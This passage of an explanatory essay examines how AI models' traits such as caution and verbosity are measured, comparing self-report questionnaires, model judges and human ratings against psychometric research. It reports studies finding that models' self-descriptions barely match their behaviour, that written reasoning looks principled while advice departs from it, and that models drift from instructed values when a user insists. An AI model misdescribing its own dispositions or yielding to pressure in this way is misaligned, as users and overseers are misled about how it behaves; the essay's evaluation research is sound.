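To measure behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 casual requests, such as one for restaurant recommendations, and collected five answers to each from every model, 2,500 in all. Three model judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated the answers on the five traits, but no judge rated answers from its own developer's models. A group of 151 people also gave 906 ratings of a sample of 300 answers, with a median of 37 ratings per model. Software counted words, disclaimers, offers of further help and other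 text features.

This table shows the correlations across the 25 models. "Ceiling" is the highest correlation between self-report and human ratings that their reliabilities allow on average, and "corrected" is the observed correlation after Spearman's correction.

| Trait | Self-report and humans | Ceiling | Corrected | Self-report and judges | Humans and judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
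| Deference | −0.10 | 0.55 | −0.18 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.78 | −0.18 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.14 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | | | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and judges agreed fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.51. That is higher than in the study of trainee psychologists, where trainees' and teammates' ratings correlated only 0.31 to 0.46 on the four traits that Campbell and Fiske singled out as most valid. Much of the remaining disagreement between people and judges is probably noise in the human ratings. Correcting for that noise alone would raise the average correlation to about 0.77.

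Self-reports and human ratings had an average correlation of only 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). Guardedness is the most informative case because its human ratings were the most reliable and agreed best with the judges. Claude Opus 4.6's self-reported guardedness was 1.98 standard deviations below the average model's, but people rated it slightly above average. Llama 4 Maverick also described itself as a little less guarded than average, while people rated it 1.92 standard deviations above.

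However, most of the 20 requests were not meant to test caution, and a request about restaurants gives a model little reason to be guarded. On the four requests that Contreras chose to test guardedness, the correlation between guardedness and self-report was 0.35 instead of −0.14. Contreras treats this result as a hypothesis because the interval runs from −0.05 to 0.62 and each model had only six to nine ratings on these requests. The result is a good reason to repeat the study with more requests that call for caution.

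### The two exceptions

Self-reported verbosity correlated 0.40 with human ratings, which is 71% of the ceiling, but the interval (−0.18 to 0.70) includes zero. Comparing the models separately on each of the 20 requests was more sensitive, and gave an average correlation of 0.22 that was unlikely to be chance (p = 0.008). But self-reported verbosity barely predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12). It was most clearly linked to offers of further help (0.35), so the models' self-reports may reflect unrequested extras more than length.

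The judges' verbosity ratings correlated 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings. Contreras takes this as evidence that model judges give too much weight to length, a concern that also applies to labels for caution. But the human verbosity ratings have a reliability of only 0.31, and correcting for this would raise their correlation with word count to about 0.79. The raw figures therefore exaggerate the difference, and people may rely on length nearly as much as the judges do.

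Noise does not explain the responsiveness result as easily. Self-report correlated 0.53 with the model judges' ratings but 0.18 with the human ratings, or 0.26 after correction. A developer who checked the questionnaire only against model judges would conclude that it worked reasonably well. Both the self-reports and the judges' ratings may reflect an idea of how a helpful assistant sounds that people do not fully share. Adjusting for length, formatting and exclamation marks did not weaken the correlation between self-report and the judges' ratings, so those features do not explain it.

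Contreras calls this finding suggestive. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 has a p-value of 0.04, but this was only one of five possible tests. A second test asked whether a single shared trait could explain all three sets of scores. If it could, the correlation between self-report and humans should be at least as large as the product of the other two correlations, about 0.32. The observed correlation of 0.18 is lower, but the interval for the shortfall includes zero.

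### What the study leaves open

Contreras acknowledges several other limits. The models are not independent, the behaviour comes from only 20 requests, and people often disagreed about individual answers. The judges also agreed with one another less than planned on three of the five traits. A count of refusal phrases was useless as a measure of guardedness, because people rated models that used more of these phrases as less guarded.

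An earlier version of the analysis averaged some items without first reversing their scores. Correcting this did not change the main conclusion, but it weakened the finding on responsiveness and removed a positive correlation for guardedness.

The format of the questionnaire may matter more. Contreras compared models' scores on the 240 rated statements with their scores on the 60 situations, which were meant to measure the same traits, and found an average correlation of −0.07. Models that described themselves as likely to refuse were no more likely to choose refusal in a described situation. Contreras concludes that the gap between self-report and behaviour is a property of models' self-report in general, but the study compared only the rated statements with behaviour. It therefore gives strong evidence against rating scales and much weaker evidence about other ways of asking.

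Response habits could also contribute. The boldness and verbosity scales kept few reversed items, so a model that prefers high numbers would score high on both. Meyer and colleagues' work on 56 models suggests that such habits are common. Self-reports might predict behaviour a little better if researchers removed the effect of these habits, though the scales with more reversed items did no better here.

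### Why two questionnaires are a weaker test

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025). They gave 18 models two questionnaires that measure the Big Five personality traits, one with 300 items and one with 44. For the best models, Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, the average correlation between the two measures of each trait was 0.90. For models not trained to follow instructions, it was close to zero.

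They also tested discriminant validity by checking how far the correlation for the same trait exceeded those for different traits, and wanted an average difference of at least 0.40. The difference was 0.51 for Flan-PaLM 540B and 0.48 for GPT-4o, but only 0.28 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, despite its same-trait correlation of 0.84. GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores for different traits must therefore have correlated at about 0.56 on average, so the 0.84 alone would have made its results look better than they were.

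These results are consistent with Contreras's because the two studies tested different things. Serapio-García and colleagues used two questionnaires, both made up of self-descriptions rated on a five-point scale, and many of the items overlap. A model that links "talkative" with "the life of the party" can answer both items consistently without being talkative in conversation. Serapio-García and colleagues also checked the scores against 11 tests of related qualities, such as aggression and creativity, but these were questionnaires too.

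Campbell and Fiske describe the same problem in people. In one study, people completed a personality inventory and rated themselves directly on the same five traits, and their peers rated them on those traits. The inventory and the self-ratings correlated 0.52 on average, while the peers' ratings correlated only 0.33 with the inventory and 0.39 with the self-ratings. Campbell and Fiske think the first correlation is inflated because both methods rely on people describing themselves.

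The design of the 18-model study adds another shared influence. To get many different scores from each model, Serapio-García and colleagues combined 50 short biographies with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the answers, and used all 1,250 versions in both questionnaires. If one way of presenting the answers led a model to choose higher numbers, it would do so in both, which would raise the correlation. The differences between traits show that this cannot fully explain the best models' results.

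Serapio-García and colleagues also found that instructing four models to adopt a personality changed both their questionnaire scores and the social media posts they wrote. This behavioural evidence shows that a model can play a role consistently, but a company would usually want to know whether a model's score without such instructions predicts how it will treat customers. Contreras tested something closer to that.

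### How many models a comparison needs

Correlations across a few dozen models are imprecise. The usual way to calculate the uncertainty is to convert the correlation to a scale on which its errors roughly follow a bell curve:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a standard error of 1 / √(n − 3)

For r = 0.50 and n = 25 models, Fisher's z is 0.55 and its standard error is 1 / √22 = 0.21. The 95% interval on the z scale runs from 0.13 to 0.97, which converts back to correlations from about 0.13 to 0.75, so the two methods could be almost unrelated or agree very well. With 100 models, the interval for the correlation would still run from 0.34 to 0.63.

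Campbell and Fiske's criteria need even more data, because they compare one correlation with another. In the invented matrix, caution passed one check because 0.55 is higher than 0.45. With 60 models, the intervals are about 0.34 to 0.71 and 0.22 to 0.63, so this result could easily be chance. The questionnaire's failure, at 0.30 against 0.75, is much clearer.

Related models add to the uncertainty. In an extreme case, a study might include 12 nearly identical models from one developer and 13 from another. Any two measures on which the developers differed would correlate at close to 1 or −1, but the study would effectively contain only two observations. Contreras's 25 models come from 17 developers. If models from the same developer were copies of one another, the interval around a correlation of 0.50 would widen to about 0.03 to 0.79. In reality, models from the same developer fall somewhere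 between copies and independent observations. Models from different developers may also resemble one another if they learned from the same text or from each other's outputs.

A simple check is to remove one developer's models at a time. When Contreras did this, no correlation of 0.20 or more changed sign, but the correlation between self-report and human ratings for verbosity ranged from 0.20 to 0.47. Without OpenAI's four models, the factor analysis also produced a rather different version of the verbosity trait. Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models.

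### Model size as a common cause

Two methods can also agree because both respond to something other than the value, such as model size. Larger models might write more caveats in conversation and choose more careful answers in a questionnaire simply because they have learned more about what can go wrong.

Suppose that each method's caution scores correlate 0.60 with model size, and the two methods correlate 0.40 with each other. The partial correlation estimates how well they would agree among models of the same size:

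(0.40 − 0.60 × 0.60) / (1 − 0.60²) = 0.04 / 0.64 ≈ 0.06

Nearly all the agreement would then come from size. But this calculation can remove too much, since larger models might really be more cautious, and that difference matters to anyone choosing between a large and a small model.

Kearns addresses a similar problem with benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions for AI models. Ordinary factor models leave out an AI model's size, so what they measure as ability tends to be size. The scaling-law models that computer scientists use to predict performance include size but leave out measurement error, and their estimates fit the observed benchmarks too closely. In Kearns's model, size helps determine an AI model's abilities, and those abilities then determine its scores, with some error. On a large set of results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of AI models, Kearns's model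 fitted better than ordinary factor models after accounting for complexity. It also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the analysis more accurately than the scaling-law approach.

The same structure might suit values, because it would let a model's size affect its caution without treating every effect of size as a change in caution. It would probably need changes, since abilities generally improve with size, while values may depend more on what a developer trains for. Many developers also do not publish their models' sizes, so researchers would have to use a substitute such as general benchmark performance.

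### Agreement between models and between conversations

All the correlations in Contreras's main results compare models. Methods can correlate highly across models and still disagree about individual conversations, because averaging cancels out much of the disagreement about particular answers. For the 300 answers that both people and judges rated, the two sets of ratings for guardedness correlated at 0.60 answer by answer, and at 0.78 once Contreras averaged them for each model. For deference, the figures were 0.14 and 0.38.

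Agreement at the two levels can even point in opposite directions, as in this invented example. A labeller and human raters each score three answers from three models for caution:

| Model | Labeller's scores | Human scores for the same answers | Average from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 | 2 |
| B | 3, 4, 5 | 5, 4, 3 | 4 |
| C | 5, 6, 7 | 7, 6, 5 | 6 |

The labeller's average score for each model matches people's average exactly, so it ranks the models as people do. Within each model, however, the answers it scores highest are the ones people consider least cautious. This could happen if the labeller counts caveats. A cautious model might write more caveats overall but put most of them in answers about trivial matters, and give a short, firm warning when the risk is serious. A researcher could use this labeller to compare models, but not to pick out cautious answers for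 review.

Two questionnaires can also agree within every model but rank the models quite differently, because each model might have its own constant tendency to score higher on one of them. The correlations that Serapio-García and colleagues report do not rule this out, since they were calculated separately for each model, across the 1,250 versions of the prompt. The 0.90 for GPT-4o means that a biography that raised its score on one questionnaire also tended to raise its score on the other.

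Researchers should therefore test agreement at the level of the claim they want to make. To support a claim that models differ in caution, two methods have to agree on how the models differ, and the same applies to claims about languages. Anthropic's 2026 study has 309,815 conversations but only three models. Human ratings of a few thousand of those conversations could show precisely how well the labels match people's judgement of single answers, but a correlation across only three models would mean little. With so few models, it is better to check whether another method finds a difference between Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 in the same direction and of a similar size.

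## Explaining why methods disagree

In the invented matrix of 60 models, the questionnaire score for caution and the count of cautious actions correlated at only 0.15. A correlation that low has four common explanations. One measure may be unreliable, with scores that are mostly noise. One may be biased and partly track something else, such as a habit of choosing high numbers. The two may measure different constructs that share a name. Or caution may change with context, so that a model is careful in chat but not when it handles invoices.

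The right remedy depends on which explanation is true. More data reduces noise but does not correct bias. If caution really changes with context, neither measure needs fixing, and averaging them would hide the change.

### A check for each explanation

Unreliability is the easiest explanation to test. Researchers run each method twice on the same models, with fresh samples, and see how well the two sets of scores agree. In the matrix, both methods were reliable enough that two measures of the same thing would correlate at about 0.86, so unreliability explains almost none of the shortfall.

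To test a measure for bias, researchers change the suspected cause of error while keeping the expressed value the same, for example by reversing questionnaire items or padding answers. If the ranking of the models changes, the measure partly depends on wording or length.

If the two methods measure different constructs, each should predict something the other does not. Questionnaire scores might predict what a model tells a customer who asks whether it double-checks its work, while action counts might predict what it does in a new task. A questionnaire that measured only a response habit would predict little besides scores on other questionnaires.

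Context is harder to isolate, because comparing a questionnaire with office tasks changes the method and the setting together. The solution is to use both methods in both settings. Researchers could have a labeller read chats and office transcripts, and have a program count requests for confirmation in each. These invented correlations show what they would look for:

| Scores compared | If context causes the disagreement | If method causes it |
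|---|---|---|
| Labels and counts, both from chat | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Labels and counts, both from office tasks | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Labels from chat and labels from office tasks | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Counts from chat and counts from office tasks | 0.15 | 0.60 |

Several explanations can hold at once, as psychologists found when they compared what people report about themselves with what they do in the laboratory.

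### Self-control and the reliability paradox

In 2011, Angela Duckworth and Margaret Kern combined 282 samples to see whether different measures of self-control agree. Laboratory researchers often use the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a printed word that spells a different colour. Others ask people how well they resist temptation. Correlations between self-reports and tasks of this kind ranged from −0.02 to 0.18, according to *Interference scores have inadequate concurrent and convergent validity*, which reviews the results.

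Part of the reason is that such tasks rank people poorly. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, gave students seven well-known tasks twice, about three weeks apart, along with an impulsivity questionnaire. Three groups of students took part, so some measures have more than one result:

| Measure | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Impulsivity questionnaire, five scales | 0.70 to 0.91 |
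| Failures to withhold a key press (go/no-go task) | 0.76 and 0.76 |
| Slowing when word and colour conflict (Stroop task) | 0.60 and 0.66 |
| Slowing when surrounding arrows point the wrong way (flanker task) | 0.40 and 0.57 |
| Speed of stopping a response already under way | 0.36 and 0.49 |
| Faster responses to a large letter than to the small letters forming it | 0 |

Paradoxically, these tasks are well known for producing effects that replicate. In a large replication project that Hedge and colleagues cite, every attempt to reproduce the Stroop effect succeeded. In their own data, the large-letter effect was also highly robust and about the same size in both sessions, but how strongly a person showed it in the first session did not predict how strongly they showed it in the second.

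The explanation lies in the formula for reliability:

reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + variance between sessions + error variance)

An experiment gives a clear average effect when everyone responds alike, but its reliability is then low because people differ so little. This can happen even when the error is small. In the first group, the typical error in the flanker slowing was only 15 milliseconds, compared with 24 and 32 for the two reaction times used to calculate it. Its reliability was still lower (0.40 against 0.74 and 0.66), because subtracting one time from the other removed a larger share of the differences between people than of the error.

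The same thing can happen with AI models. Suppose that mentioning chest pain raises the share of a model's answers that contain a warning by 30 points on average, and that mentioning a deadline lowers it by 5:

| Change to the request | Average effect | Spread between models (standard deviation) | Error (standard deviation) | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | +30 points | 3 | 3 | 9 / (9 + 9) = 0.50 |
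| Deadline | −5 points | 10 | 3 | 100 / (100 + 9) = 0.92 |

The chest-pain test shows very clearly that models respond to danger, but it ranks them poorly. The deadline test ranks them well despite its small average effect, so a developer who picked the test with the larger average effect would pick the wrong one for comparing models.

*Clarifying the reliability paradox* argues, contrary to some researchers, that low reliability matters for comparing groups as well as for ranking individuals, because noise also shrinks the difference between groups relative to the spread of scores. Noise would affect a comparison of one developer's models with another's in the same way. The problem is at least partly fixable. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* reports redesigned decision-conflict tasks that gave reliable individual scores in under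 100 trials each.

Noise can't explain all the disagreement about self-control. With a task reliability of 0.5 and a questionnaire reliability of 0.8, two measures of the same trait would correlate at about 0.63, far above the observed 0.18. When Hedge and colleagues corrected the correlations between their own tasks for noise, one pair rose from 0.52 to 0.90, which suggests that failing to withhold a key press and being slow to stop are nearly the same thing. But the correlation between slowing on the Stroop and flanker tasks rose only from 0.14 to 0.25, and some other pairs correlated negatively. They offer the corrected figures as illustrations rather than firm estimates. Even so, laboratory tests of "self-control" seem to measure several abilities, and a questionnaire about everyday temptation may measure something different from all of them.

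### Risk preference across 39 measures

The largest test of this kind concerns people's willingness to take risks. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, had 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin spend a day completing 39 measures. Twenty-two were questionnaire scores. Nine came from behavioural tasks, such as choosing between gambles, most of them for real money. Eight recorded how often people reported doing risky things, such as smoking or gambling. The average correlations, after adjustment for age, sex and study centre, were:

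| | Questionnaires | Tasks | Reported frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Tasks | | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Reported frequency | | | 0.18 |

The tasks hardly agree even with one another. When Frey and colleagues ranked everyone on each task and averaged the ranks, the averages looked almost as they would if the rankings had been random.

Noise again explains part of the disagreement. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, which covers 358 measures of risk preference, found behavioural tasks considerably less stable over time than self-reports. But correcting the correlation of 0.06 for reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 would raise it only to about 0.09. A better explanation is that the tasks measure different things. Their designers often built them to isolate one mental process, such as learning from experience or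 weighing gains against losses, and a person can be bold in one task and timid in another.

The questionnaires did better, producing a general factor (a single dimension of willingness to take risks) that also extended to the reported activities. As *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* summarises, this factor captured 61% of the variation that the statistical model explained, alongside seven narrower factors for areas such as health and finance. The general factor had a retest reliability of 0.85 among the 109 people who returned after six months.

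Questionnaires and reported activities are less independent than they seem, because both rely on what people say about themselves. Someone who likes to appear daring could exaggerate on both. Comparing the questionnaires with breath tests for smoking or bank records for gambling would show how much of the 0.13 link remains when the activities aren't self-reported.

### Implicit and explicit attitudes

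Psychologists have had the same dispute over attitudes. The Implicit Association Test, introduced in 1998, measures how much faster people sort words and pictures when, for example, flowers share a key with pleasant words rather than unpleasant ones. Its advocates hoped it would reveal attitudes that people hide or do not know they have. In 2005, Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues combined 126 studies and found an average correlation of 0.24 between test scores and stated attitudes.

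Hofmann's group looked at what affected the correlation. It was higher when people gave their self-reports spontaneously, which suggests that some of the disagreement comes from people editing their answers. It was also higher when the two measures covered more closely matching topics, which suggests that some studies had compared different constructs. Researchers can use the same approach on AI models by looking for conditions under which two methods agree better.

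### Which measure to believe

One response to such results is to trust the measure that predicts outcomes. Ralph Hertwig, a co-author of the 39-measure study, takes roughly this view. In a statement published by the German science news service idw, he said the behavioural tasks clearly don't assess risk preference across situations. He concluded from the self-reports and reported activities that risk preference is a personality characteristic in its own right.

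Prediction is a sensible standard, but the method that predicts best in psychology may not predict best for AI. A person filling in a questionnaire can draw on years of memories of what they did, while a language model has no comparable record of its earlier conversations. In the 25-model study, self-reports barely matched what people saw in the models' answers.

Other researchers split the construct into parts. *Decomposing Self-Control* separates resisting temptation, putting up with something unpleasant and ignoring distractions. Its new task correlated 0.19 with self-reported self-control, but only the temptation part of the task was related to the self-reports. Conventional tasks showed no significant relation. *How do trait self-control constructs and discounting relate to each other* found that self-control scales correlated moderately with each other, but only very weakly with measures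 of how strongly people prefer smaller rewards now to larger ones later. It suggests that the scales measure different facets of a larger attribute. For risk, *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency* uses a general scale and also measures attraction to risk separately in six areas, including health, finance and careers.

Splitting the construct keeps what is useful in each measure. It also fits the advice to use both questionnaires and tasks, which *Is individualism-collectivism associated with self-control?* attributes to Duckworth and Kern's review. But a researcher can defend any failed measure by claiming that it measures a new construct, so the new construct should have to predict something that the old one did not.

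A more radical option is to give up the idea of a general trait. The psychologist Walter Mischel argued in 1968 that people's behaviour correlates too weakly across situations to support broad traits such as honesty. In later work with Yuichi Shoda, he replaced them with "if–then" patterns. One child at a summer camp might become aggressive when other children teased him, another when an adult told him off, and each pattern was fairly stable. Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017), in *The risk elicitation puzzle*, start from evidence that people's measured preference for risk changes considerably with the method, and ask whether any single behavioural method is valid. Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein had long argued that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it. If so, the methods may disagree because there is no fixed quantity to measure.

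Risk preference has a general factor that stays stable over six months, so rejecting the idea of a general trait goes too far there. Rejecting it may be more accurate for language models, which don't obviously have to behave the same way in a chat and in an accounting system. Three recent studies provide evidence on this.

### Stated values and the advice a model gives

In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) tested whether models act on the values they state. They built 4,941 requests for advice and asked each model which of Schwartz's ten values an adviser should encourage, discourage or treat as neutral in that case. The model then gave its advice, once directly and once after four steps of written reasoning. OpenAI models identified the values in the advice and its stance on each.

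The researchers scored the match with the F1 measure, which rewards advice for carrying out the stated stances and penalises it for adding others. A perfect match scores 1 and random stances score about 0.30. These are the results on 500 of the requests:

| Model | Direct advice | Advice after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
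| Qwen3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |

Reasoning made the match worse in three of the four models. Rakshit and colleagues call this pseudo-deliberation, meaning that the reasoning looks principled but the advice does not follow it. GPT-4o often mentioned stimulation, power and achievement in its reasoning but left them out of its advice, while security and universalism (concern for all people and nature) carried over more often. The researchers suggest that training for socially acceptable answers may filter out the more self-interested values.

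Measurement error is another possible explanation. The stated values seem reliable, since different wordings of the question gave the same stance 92% of the time in a trial with GPT-4o mini. The labels are noisier, with a kappa of 0.62 against human judgement. Label errors probably lower every score in the table, but they don't obviously explain why reasoning lowers the scores further.

Bias in the scoring is a bigger concern, because an unmentioned value counts as neutral. The study's second measure scores each stance as −1, 0 or +1, adds up the ten differences between stated and expressed stances, and divides by 20 to get a distance. Suppose a model says that six values deserve encouragement, and its advice promotes three of them and never mentions the other three. The advice doesn't contradict any stated stance, but the distance is still 3 / 20 = 0.15. GPT-4o's average distance was 0.1685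 for direct advice, so omissions alone could account for most of it. The labelling instructions also make omissions more likely, because the labeller is supposed to leave a value out when in doubt.

After reasoning, the average distance rose to 0.1785. The increase amounts to 0.2 of a step per request, or one extra omission in every five answers. It is unlikely to be chance, but it may not be a failure. People reason partly to decide which considerations should not count, and an adviser who thinks about a client's status and then sets it aside has not been inconsistent. It would help to count contradictions separately from omissions, and to ask each model for only the two or three values it would put first, since a short answer can't promote six.

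When Rakshit and colleagues had other models rewrite GPT-4o's direct advice to fit its stated values, the score rose from 0.451 to as much as 0.577. Revising only the reasoning hardly helped (0.432 to 0.444). They used the same labelling method to guide and grade the rewrites, which could inflate the gain. But people who compared the answers without knowing which was which also preferred the rewritten advice in 65% to 68% of cases, excluding ties, so at least some of the original gap was visible to human readers.

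### Short choices and long arguments

*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) compared short and long answers from five families of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For the short answers, a model chose between two actions in each of 1,360 everyday dilemmas, and the researchers ranked 301 values by how well they explained its choices. For the long answers, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments about a dilemma, starting with those that reflected its preferred values. GPT-4o labelled the values in each argument, and a value scored higher the earlier it appeared.

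The two rankings correlated only weakly. Rankings from long answers also tended to agree poorly with each other when the answers differed in length, although the rankings from 10 and 20 arguments agreed better with each other than either did with the ranking from five. Training the models to follow human preferences made the rankings somewhat more consistent on the dilemmas, but not reliably so on broader social questions.

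Nair and Wang also repeated the long answers ten times, which tests for noise. OLMo 7B's ranking of the values varied considerably between runs, so noise alone may explain why its long answers matched its short answers poorly. For most of the other models, the rankings agreed across runs significantly better than chance. Noise could still affect their results, because statistically significant agreement can be modest and some of the 301 values may appear in too few dilemmas for a stable score.

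The short version, however, asks what to do, while the long version asks for an ordered list of reasons, so they differ in more than length. A model might choose to report a friend's theft because of honesty, but open its list with fairness because that makes a more persuasive first paragraph. The two versions would then be measuring different constructs. The comparison between 5, 10 and 20 arguments is better evidence about length, because the task stays the same. To fully separate the effect of length from a difference in constructs, researchers could ask for a one-sentence decision with a reason and for a long essay that ends in a decision, then compare the decisions and the reasons separately.

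### Values over ten turns

The values a model expresses can also change as a conversation goes on. *Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models in ten-turn conversations, with another model playing the user. Each conversation involved a trade-off between two reasonable values, either self-direction and security or universalism and power. The researchers steered the assistant towards one value, with written instructions or by altering its activations, while the user pushed for the same value or the opposite one. A probe measured the balance between the two values after every reply.

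Without a push from either the user or the assistant, all three models leaned towards self-direction and universalism. When only the user pushed, the assistant tended to follow. When the two pushed in opposite directions, the side that matched the model's original leaning won in 39 of 48 cases, whether it was the assistant or the user.

Early success often faded in later replies. With written instructions to favour self-direction and a user who wanted security, Qwen3 14B scored 2.10 towards self-direction in its first reply but only 0.1 to 0.4 after that. Llama 3.1 70B fell more gradually, from 1.13 to 0.40, while the 8B version stayed between 0.55 and 0.83. Qwen would therefore have ranked well above Llama 8B in a test of the first reply but below it in a test of the tenth.

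This looks like a value that changes with context, but the probe could be misreading later replies. Liscio and colleagues trained the probe on separate pieces of text rather than conversations, and did not check its readings against human judgement. Every conversation opened with a fixed message that set out the dilemma, so a first reply might discuss independence directly while later ones deal with practical details. The probe would then have less to detect in later replies, even if the advice stayed the same. Qwen's score also fell in conversations with no steering. Blind human ratings of first and last replies would show whether the advice had changed.

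The probe can also mislead because a value score can stay stable while the replies collapse into repetition. Altering the activations sometimes kept the value more stable than written instructions did, but it could also make the text incoherent. When the researchers steered Qwen towards security this way and the user pushed in the same direction, a model judge rated its coherence at 25 out of 100, compared with 83.5 without steering.

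### When variation counts as error

Nair and Wang treat a change in values between short and long answers as a defect, as Rakshit and colleagues do advice that departs from stated values. They reason that a developer who approves a model because of its answers to short questions needs those answers to predict what it will write to customers. If they don't, the evaluation gives false reassurance.

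Liscio and colleagues take the opposite position, that the right balance of values is personal and depends on context. On this view, an assistant would be a worse adviser if it gave security the same weight for a retired couple as for a 20-year-old traveller, and treating the difference as noise would discard the most useful information. Mischel's if–then patterns also support measuring each situation separately, since two people with the same average can differ in every situation that matters.

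Lee Cronbach described a similar divide in psychology in 1957, between experimenters and researchers who study how individuals differ. Hedge and colleagues quote him as writing that differences between individuals had been "an annoyance rather than a challenge to the experimenter".

The disagreement is easier to settle if researchers separate measurement error from faults in the model. If the same change in a model's expressed values recurs whenever researchers recreate the context, it is not random error, and a claim about that context should include it. Whether the change is a fault depends on what caused it. It is appropriate for a model to become less cautious in response to new facts, but it may be a fault if the model does so because the user keeps insisting.

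Researchers can vary the two causes separately. Suppose the owner of the planned café asks whether to sign the lease, and a study counts how often a model advises waiting:

| | Owner asks once | Owner keeps insisting |
|---|---|---|
| No savings mentioned | 80% | 45% |
| Savings cover a year's rent | 40% | 38% |

In this invented result, the savings lower the model's caution by 40 points, which is reasonable because the risk is smaller. Insistence alone lowers it by 35 points, although nothing about the café has changed. If both effects recurred, they would be real features of the model, but only the second is a reason to retrain it. An average over the four cells (51%) would show neither effect. A bank that wanted to offer the model to small businesses would need to know about the 45%, because owners who badly want a lease are likely to insist.

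## Combining several measures, or reporting them separately

A bank choosing a model for its small-business customers may have label counts, scenario results and human ratings for each candidate, and it will probably want to combine them into a single score. Whether that makes sense depends first on how the measures relate to the construct.

### Constructs that cause their indicators, and constructs made of them

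Flu causes fever, coughing and aching muscles. A doctor who sees all three infers one illness behind them, and a faulty thermometer does little harm because the other signs remain. But if poverty is defined broadly to include health and schooling, a household is poor partly *because* its water is dirty and its children are out of school, and those two problems need not have a common underlying cause.

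*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) sets out the two corresponding models. In a reflective model, the construct generates each indicator:

indicator = loading × construct + error

In a formative model, the construct is a weighted score of its indicators:

construct = weight₁ × indicator₁ + weight₂ × indicator₂ + …

The choice has practical consequences:

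| | Construct causes the indicators | Indicators make up the construct |
|---|---|---|
| Correlations between indicators | Should be clearly positive | Can be anything, including zero |
| Effect of dropping an indicator | Less precision | A different construct |
| Source of the weights | The data | A judgement about what matters |
| Meaning of disagreement | Mostly error | Information about the case |

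A latent-variable model suits the first kind because it estimates the construct from what the indicators have in common and treats the rest as error. It would be the wrong model for poverty. If dirty water happened to be unrelated to schooling and health, the model would give it a weight near zero, however many people had to drink it, while a weighted index would still count it.

Bollen and Bauldry (2011) argue in *Three Cs in Measurement Models* that two categories are too few. Besides the indicators that a construct produces, they distinguish causal indicators, which share a concept and affect the construct; composite indicators, whose weights only define a total; and covariates, which affect the construct without measuring it. An AI model's size is probably a covariate of caution, because it may affect how cautious the model is but would not belong in a caution score.

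### Which kind is caution?

If training gives a model one general tendency to be careful, that tendency would cause its warnings in chat, requests for confirmation and admissions of doubt, so these indicators should rise and fall together. A developer could instead list the careful behaviours it wants and call their total "caution". That total is an index, and the behaviours in it need not be related.

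Correlations alone can't settle whether two behaviours have a common cause. Two behaviours may correlate because the developer trained both separately, and two signs of one tendency may correlate weakly because the measures are poor. Training one behaviour and checking whether the other changes would be more informative. Suppose a developer trained a model only to confirm payments before making them. If the model also began to warn café owners about their leases in chat, that would suggest a common cause. If nothing changed in chat, the two behaviours would be better treated as separate parts of an index.

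The values behind Anthropic's axis from deference to caution tend to appear together, which looks like evidence for a common cause. But the labels come only from chat, so they can't show whether caution with tools has the same source. Kearns explains that a latent factor model includes a term for measurement error, while principal component analysis splits the scores into weights and components with no such term. An axis position calculated by principal component analysis is therefore an index that includes any labelling mistakes. Its weights come from the spread of the data, not from anyone's view of what caution requires.

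Until someone runs the intervention, it seems safest to treat caution in chat as a possible single tendency, and caution across chat, payments and file systems as an index. Even if a common tendency exists, it may not be what matters to a user. *Constructed measures and causal inference* (2020) points out that researchers often assume the underlying variable causes the effects, when the individual indicators may cause them instead. In a hospital, the model protects a patient by checking the dose, whatever its general level of caution.

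### Democracy: a model of the raters

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, uses a latent-variable model to combine expert opinions. *The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Around five experts independently rate each country in each year. For example, they rate how far the authorities respect freedom from political killings, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (fully). Experts make mistakes because governments hide such killings, and two experts may also rate the same conditions differently, one choosing "somewhat respected" and the other "mostly respected".

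In the model, each expert perceives the true value with some error, then reports the category into which that perception falls. The model estimates the size of each expert's typical error and the thresholds at which they move from one category to the next.

Suppose a country's true value is 0.8 on the underlying scale and two experts both perceive it correctly. The first says "mostly" for anything between 0.5 and 1.5, and the second says "somewhat" for anything between 0 and 1.0. Their answers are scored 3 and 2, and a simple average of 2.5 makes them appear to disagree. Once the thresholds are known, the answers are compatible, and together they place the country between 0.5 and 1.0, a narrower range than either expert gives alone. In practice the thresholds and perceptions are uncertain, so the model produces a range of probable values instead of firm limits.

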